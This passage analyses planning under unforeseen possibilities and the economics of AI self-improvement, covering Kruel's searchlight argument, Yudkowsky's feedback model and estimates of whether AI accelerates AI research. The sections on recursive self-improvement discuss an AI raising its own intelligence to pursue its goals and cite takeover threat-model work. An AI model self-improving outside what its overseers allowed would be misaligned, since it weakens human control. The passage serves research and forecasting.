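Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule fixes how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of new possibilities, but they defend a rule for someone who expects this to happen. If she can say how confident she might be afterwards, her present confidence should be the average of those possible levels, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a project leader gives her method a 70% chance of working, but expects that after a year of unforeseen problems her estimate is equally likely to be 60% or 40%. Her present estimate should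 then be 50%, unless she has some reason to distrust her later judgement. She can therefore allow now for surprises she can't describe.

### What a plan can contain

Reserves are the simplest provision for surprises, because nobody needs to know in advance what the money will be for. Suppose a funder can spend a million dollars now on projects that return $1.20 in benefits per dollar. If it waits a year, the projects still available will return $1.10. There is a 15% chance that something unforeseen will come up during the year and return *r* dollars per dollar spent. Waiting is better if

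0.15 × *r* + 0.85 × 1.10 > 1.20

which means that *r* must be more than about 1.77. The funder still has to guess whether a typical new opportunity would be that good. But it can turn down the bad ones, so they cost it only the year's delay. The conservationist is in a worse position, because she can't turn down the bad surprises once she has released the moth.

Reserves need not be cash. The freedom of Howard Hughes investigators to change projects keeps their time and laboratories available for something unexpected.

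Trying different methods protects a programme from problems that nobody has thought of, but only if the methods don't share those problems. If each of two methods has a 30% chance of running into a fatal surprise, and the surprises are unrelated, both methods fail 9% of the time. If the same surprise would stop both, they fail together 30% of the time, and the second method adds no protection. The Manhattan Project benefited from already having a second plutonium bomb design under way when it had to give up the first. Nobody can check whether two methods share an unknown flaw, so planners can only choose methods that differ in as many ways as seem relevant, such as their materials, theories and staff.

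Reversible choices limit the damage from a bad surprise. The conservationist can stop uprooting cactus at any time, but she can't recapture the moths once she releases them. She could first keep some in a closed greenhouse with native plants and see what they eat. A trial like this reveals only effects that occur on a small scale. Steele and Stefánsson note that nobody has tried solar geoengineering at close to the scale needed to counter climate change, and some of its effects might not appear in smaller trials.

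All of these provisions depend on somebody noticing the surprise. Controls like those Baker and Dunbar studied help people notice. A laboratory can also record more than its current hypothesis requires and keep the records. Arthur Goodspeed could recognise his accidental X-ray picture years later only because it still existed. Measures such as AutoDiscovery's Bayesian surprise can help people search stored data, though only for what somebody recorded.

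Governments and companies also use scenario planning. Planners choose the factors that matter most and combine their extreme values. For greenhouse gas emissions, one scenario might combine a large population with slow technological progress. Computers can generate up to millions of scenarios and group them into a few that people can understand. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that such methods work best when later surprises only add detail to existing scenarios. A discovery that introduces a new factor would fall outside every scenario.

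### DiGiovanni's objection

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about how to do good under deep uncertainty, thinks that unawareness can leave people with no basis for comparing their options at all. His target is impartial altruism, the aim of doing what is best for everyone affected, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues from three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, one must have reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, who could weigh up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
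2. If one's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, one has no such reason.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of their actions is that coarse.

Nobody is therefore justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds. People can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

Suppose the conservationist finds every value of *v* between −1,000 and 500 equally defensible. The expected value of releasing the moth, 57 + 0.15 × *v*, could then be anywhere from −93 to 132. She could pick a number in the middle, but DiGiovanni would call that arbitrary. His earlier essay, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), uses "unawareness-inclusive expected value" for an estimate that explicitly allows for what one has not thought of, and represents it as a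 range instead of a single number. If some defensible values favour one option and others favour the alternative, he thinks one should not compare the two.

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether unforeseen effects will be good or bad overall is no reason to assume that the benefits and harms will exactly cancel out on average. Discovering even one new consideration would also upset that balance.

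Another answer is that people who act on their best guess may do better in practice than people who refuse to compare options. *The Learning Trap*, an essay in reply to DiGiovanni, explores this with simulated agents. Simulations can show when a rule fails, but the programmer has to specify everything the agents are unaware of, so how far the results apply elsewhere depends on whether real unknown possibilities resemble the invented ones.

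A better reply for most research planning is that a plan can make the value of "something else" matter less. Suppose the conservationist runs the greenhouse trial at a cost of 2, and that it would expose 80% of harmful surprises in time for her to cancel the release. Even if every surprise has the worst value on her range, −1,000, the expected value is now

0.85 × 67 − 2 − 0.15 × 0.2 × 1,000 ≈ 25

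This is still better than uprooting, so she can choose the trial without picking a number for *v*. Her conclusion does depend on the 15% and 80% estimates and on the worst value she is prepared to consider.

DiGiovanni could accept much of this. He agrees that people can compare options when they understand the mechanisms involved and have often succeeded in similar situations. A laboratory that wants a treatment for one disease within twenty years may meet those conditions, and it can compare earlier projects that had spare money with those that didn't. An impartial altruist faces a much harder problem because she must count effects on everyone, indefinitely. DiGiovanni mentions that people who accept his first two premises might still defend saving resources until the situation is clearer. But saving also has distant effects that nobody can foresee, so it would need its own argument.

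In research, the two kinds of decision are not always easy to tell apart. The physicists who measured the spare neutrons from fission in 1939 had good reason to expect to learn whether a chain reaction was possible, but they had far less basis for judging whether the world would be better off with that knowledge.

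## Whether greater intelligence makes discovery faster

A planner who can't list every possibility might hope that a more intelligent one would think of more of them. Kruel doubted that extra intelligence would help enough to produce an intelligence explosion. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he compared intelligence to a searchlight for unknown unknowns, and asked whether the beam would lengthen faster than the gaps between discoveries. His argument has four steps:

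1. To keep raising its own intelligence, an AI must keep making discoveries, and the important ones are unknown unknowns.
2. Nobody can aim at an unknown unknown, so an intelligent agent, like evolution, finds one only by luck.
3. Each discovery may leave the next one further away, and this distance may grow faster than the agent's reach.
4. So greater intelligence may not make discovery faster, and there may be no intelligence explosion.

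Kruel was replying to people who put the probability of an intelligence explosion well above 1%. He thought they had assumed the opposite of step 3 without evidence, but he did not claim to have shown that step 3 is true.

Step 2 resembles Campbell's theory of blind variation. It can't support the conclusion alone, because an agent that relies on luck will still get lucky sooner if it tries more ideas per day. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3.

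### Distance and speed

To make step 3 exact, let the distance to a discovery be the number of ideas an AI has to try, on average, before making it. Let the AI's speed be the number of ideas it gets through per year. (An AI that can rule out half the ideas without testing them has in effect doubled its speed.) Suppose each discovery multiplies the distance to the next one by *h* and the AI's speed by *g*. If the first discovery takes a time *w*, the *n*th takes

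*w* × (*h*/*g*)^(*n* − 1)

The waits get shorter if *g* is greater than *h* and longer if it is smaller. The table gives both cases in years, with a first wait of one year.

| Discovery | Wait if *h* = 1.5, *g* = 2 | Total time | Wait if *h* = 2, *g* = 1.5 | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 3rd | 0.56 | 2.31 | 1.78 | 4.11 |
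| 4th | 0.42 | 2.73 | 2.37 | 6.48 |
| 5th | 0.32 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 9.64 |
| 10th | 0.08 | 3.77 | 13.32 | 50.27 |

When *g* is 2 and *h* is 1.5, each wait is three-quarters as long as the one before. The waits can never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 years, or four times the first wait, however many discoveries the AI makes. No real process could fit an unlimited number of discoveries into four years, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the process. When *g* is 1.5 and *h* is 2, each wait is a third longer than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

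Kruel wrote that the light would have to reach "much farther" with each increase in intelligence, but the waits shrink even if *g* exceeds *h* by only 1%, although they then add up to 101 years instead of four. In the slow case, ten discoveries take about 50 years, after which the AI searches about 58 (1.5¹⁰) times as fast as it did at the start. If step 3 is true, it therefore rules out an explosion but still allows a very large increase in intelligence.

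*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In its simplest model, more productive research at the start speeds up progress without changing whether progress amplifies itself. Likewise, an AI that starts ten times as fast makes every discovery in a tenth of the time, but *h*/*g* is unchanged. Rapid progress alone therefore does not show that an explosion has begun.

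Kruel also questioned whether an AI would improve itself, since it could use the time to pursue its goals directly. Suppose it has ten years to do as much work as possible. If doubling its speed takes one year, it can do as much in the remaining nine years as it would have done in 18 at its old speed. If doubling its speed takes six years, it can do only eight years' worth of work in the remaining four, so it would do better to start work at once.

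### Experiments that cannot be hurried

The model treats discovery as pure search, which leaves out the time often spent waiting for results from the outside world. Kruel's example was a human mind running as a computer program that wanted to learn to attract partners. However fast it thought, it would have to wait for other people to react.

Suppose every discovery also needs an experiment that takes a tenth of a year, however intelligent the AI is. In the fast case, the wait between discoveries then falls from 1.1 years towards 0.1, so the pace approaches but never reaches ten discoveries a year. If the experiment takes a whole year, the wait falls only from two years towards one, so greater intelligence can't more than double the pace.

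Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to introduce the question of how strong the feedback is. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by causing fission. The reaction grows by itself when *k* is above 1. In Chicago *k* reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

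Yudkowsky uses *k* as a label for the return an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve itself, without claiming that AI behaves like uranium. He expects that return to be high and quick because an AI could rewrite its own software or buy more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

He also describes the opposite possibility, in which the return is only the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invests 100 units of work then gets back 4.605 units. If it adds those to the original 100, it gets back 4.650, and adding that return to the original 100 instead brings 4.651. Its improvement has practically stopped after three rounds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that having a feedback loop does not determine how fast anything grows.

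### Replies to Kruel

One commenter on Kruel's post pointed out that innovation increases with the number of scientists, their ability, the time they spend on research and how well connected they are to each other. AI could greatly increase all of these, even without being more intelligent than people. The pattern is good evidence that discovery is not pure luck, though it doesn't show how quickly the returns diminish. Another commenter thought they diminish quickly, because some universities have more scientists today than they had at any time in the nineteenth century, but nobody regularly produces ideas as big as evolution.

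Someone else objected that "dumb luck" doesn't explain how discovery happens. A patient calculator can find the ten-billionth digit of pi by working out every digit before it, while an intelligent one looks for a shortcut. Kruel could answer that finding the shortcut also took luck, but luck doesn't explain why some people find shortcuts much more often than others.

Kruel had asked why no program had taught itself to play chess well "starting with nothing but the rules". In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had done so by playing against itself. This does not resolve his worry about slow feedback, because a computer can play a game of chess in a moment and determine with certainty who won. An AI could not practise in the same way to learn how a drug affects people over ten years.

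The most technical comments supported Kruel. Designing circuits and managing a computer's memory involve NP-hard problems. Every known method that always finds the best answer to such problems can take exponentially longer as they get bigger. If no better method exists, an AI might face steeply falling returns. But the same commenter noted that the cases that come up in practice may be much easier than the worst ones. Engineers can also usually settle for a circuit that improves on the last one, even if it isn't the best possible.

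### Evolution and engineers

Kruel's second step compares intelligence with evolution, and Yudkowsky thinks the two are very unequal. He gives some numbers. A new mutation that improves fitness by a small fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about

2 × ln(*N*) / *s*

generations, where *N* is the size of the population. A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading, and needs about 875 generations. Evolution also has to do things in order. A mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common, whereas an engineer can design both parts at once.

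The wheel is Yudkowsky's best example. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a few times, including one in the molecule ATP synthase. He attributes this to a lack of useful intermediate forms, since natural selection can't aim at a finished wheel. An engineer can picture the whole design and correct it before building anything. This is a strong reply to Kruel, because the wheel was an unknown unknown until someone thought of it, and people invented it while evolution mostly failed to produce it. But it doesn't explain how anyone first had the idea, which may have involved luck.

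Kruel used flight as his example, arguing that aircraft are still less efficient and less manoeuvrable than birds and insects, so intelligence can't be far ahead of evolution. Commenters replied that the comparison is unfair to large machines. Doubling an object's dimensions makes it about eight times as heavy but only about four times as strong, so small flyers have an advantage whether they evolved or were designed. Others pointed to vehicles that are faster than any animal.

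He also suggested that the noisiness of human brains helps people discover things, because they get distracted and leave the obvious path. The maze experiments offer some support, since rewarding novelty worked better there than rewarding progress. But they also weaken his point as an argument against AI, because a programmer wrote the reward for novelty into the search.

Evolution might also show whether intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises. If intelligence does get harder to improve, the later stages of human evolution should have been much slower. By Yudkowsky's rough figures, the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, but the change from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only 1.8 million. He recognises that the choice of fossils is arbitrary and that natural selection may have favoured brains more strongly in the later period. But he argues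 that even stronger selection could not have hidden sharply falling returns, because mutations with tiny advantages hardly ever spread.

That is reasonable evidence that brains did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about improvement beyond the human level, because the fossil record stops there. Engineers may also find different steps difficult. Yudkowsky accepts this possibility, though he would be astonished if engineers built an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then needed as long again to reach the human level.

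### Choosing among unknown possibilities

Yudkowsky's paper also considers unknown unknowns. Someone in the nineteenth century could not have foreseen molecular nanotechnology, and people today may be overlooking equally important possibilities, some useful and some harmful. Yudkowsky argues that a capable agent does better than the average of these possibilities because it looks for the useful ones and leaves the others alone. In his example, a contract that costs a penny but can lose a quadrillion dollars would do little harm to an agent that had the sense not to buy it. Unknown possibilities therefore add variance, which benefits an agent that chooses well.

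Suppose an agent has ten options whose true values are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If it picks one at random, it gets 0 on average. If it can see the true values and picks the best, it gets 1.54 on average, or twice that if the standard deviation is 2.

An agent that misjudges its options gains less on average. Suppose it sees each option's true value plus a random error with standard deviation *t*, and chooses the option that looks best. Its average gain is then the error-free average gain divided by √(1 + *t*²).

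| Number of options | No errors | Errors as large as the real differences (*t* = 1) | Errors three times as large (*t* = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

When its estimates have large errors, an agent that compares 100 options does only a little better than one that compares two without error. It will also get less than it expected, because the option that looks best tends to be one it has overrated. When *t* is 1, the chosen option is worth on average half its estimated value.

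The calculation also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and that no option carries a small, unnoticed risk of disaster. The moth released to control prickly pear could look like the best of ten options and still eat the native plants. Although an agent can avoid a penny contract that it understands, it can't avoid a danger it hasn't thought of, and even a superintelligence would presumably fail to think of some dangers.

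Yudkowsky's argument also leaves open Kruel's question of how long an agent would take to find possibilities. It gives a reason to expect good results from those the agent has found, much as Vingean uncertainty allows an observer to be confident that an agent will win without knowing its moves.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments against any claimed limit on what a superintelligence could do is that it might think of something people have missed. He admits that this argument seems "impossible to defeat", and that an argument nobody can defeat is insensitive to reality. If unknown possibilities brought no great returns, he doesn't know how people could find that out. He tries to avoid the problem by making the rest of his case without this argument.

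He does say that new physics can bring restrictions as well as opportunities, as it did when physicists discovered that nothing travels faster than light. He also treats the absence of visible aliens as some evidence against any undiscovered trick that would let a civilisation spread through space faster than light.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have measured something close to *h*. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. They found that across a range of industries, products and firms, the number of researchers had risen substantially while their productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling now takes more than 18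 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This gives a rough value for *h*. If chip density doubled every two years for about 45 years, it doubled about 22 times. An 18-fold increase in research over 22 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before, so *h* was about 1.14. For the waits between doublings to shrink, each doubling would have had to make the same researchers more than 14% faster. It didn't, and companies kept up the pace by hiring more people. Those researchers also used ever-faster computers, so the 14% is net of that help.

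The result supports Kruel's suspicion that discoveries get further apart, but it doesn't show what would happen if each discovery made the researchers more intelligent.

It also depends on the unit of measurement. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a note on an earlier version of the study, asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Each doubling adds twice as many components as the last, so a researcher today adds far more components than one in 1971 did. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure is how much each advance speeds up the next, which is neither percentage growth nor the number of components added.

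### AI's effect on AI research

AI research is the one field where advances might directly make the researcher more capable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, as happens in the fast case of the distance-and-speed model.

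Their simplest condition for it is

*r* × *x* × 6.5 > 1

The first term, *r*, is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. Algorithms count as better when they need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. The second, *x*, is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from an AI one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The last term means that the index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become *e* (about 2.7) times as efficient.

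Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set *r* at 1. Then *x* must be more than 1/6.5, which means that a system one point better than its predecessor would have to make research more than about 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, the feedback has a *k* below 1, and one extra point of capability eventually leads to about 0.56 of a further point, then 0.32 and so on, for a total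 of about 2.3 points.

The 9% could easily be wrong in either direction:

- **The survey.** Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answers were probably too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.
- **The models.** The fourfold figure comes from a report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.
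- **The average.** If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 17% per point and above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably rising.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. That would make *r* about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so the same 9% would exceed it. In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The study is most useful for identifying what to measure, and it gives little reason for confidence that the true value is above or below the threshold.

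Other data from 2026 show that researchers are using AI much more, but don't measure how much faster they make discoveries. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. The same source reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for 2025 models. This result is more relevant because choosing better experiments would reduce the number of ideas a researcher has to try.

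METR has also studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the whole improvement would have taken about 5,600 hours. Contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version, but they contributed little. The contest is a small problem, and newer systems may do better, since METR published the study before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

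*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The comparison suggests why early gains may not last. A robot that can reach only the lower branches saves a lot of work at first, but once those branches are bare, saving any more work requires a taller robot.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

Kruel's point about slow feedback also applies to AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. An AI that has ideas ten times as fast won't make progress ten times as fast if it has to wait for the same chips to test them.

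Progress can also stall when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.05. Overall efficiency almost doubles, but further improvements to that process can save at most another 0.05 units. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt".

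They expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result with little computation, such as making a program run faster. These are known unknowns whose solutions can be scored, like the problems given to AlphaEvolve. AI may be much less useful for the major breakthroughs that would let a system learn efficiently in a new environment. If so, progress on AI research's own benchmarks could accelerate while most other abilities improved at the usual pace.

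Cunningham and colleagues add that one kind of progress could lead to the other. An AI trying only to raise a benchmark score might come across a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything else. In Yaqub's terms, that discovery would be Walpolian.
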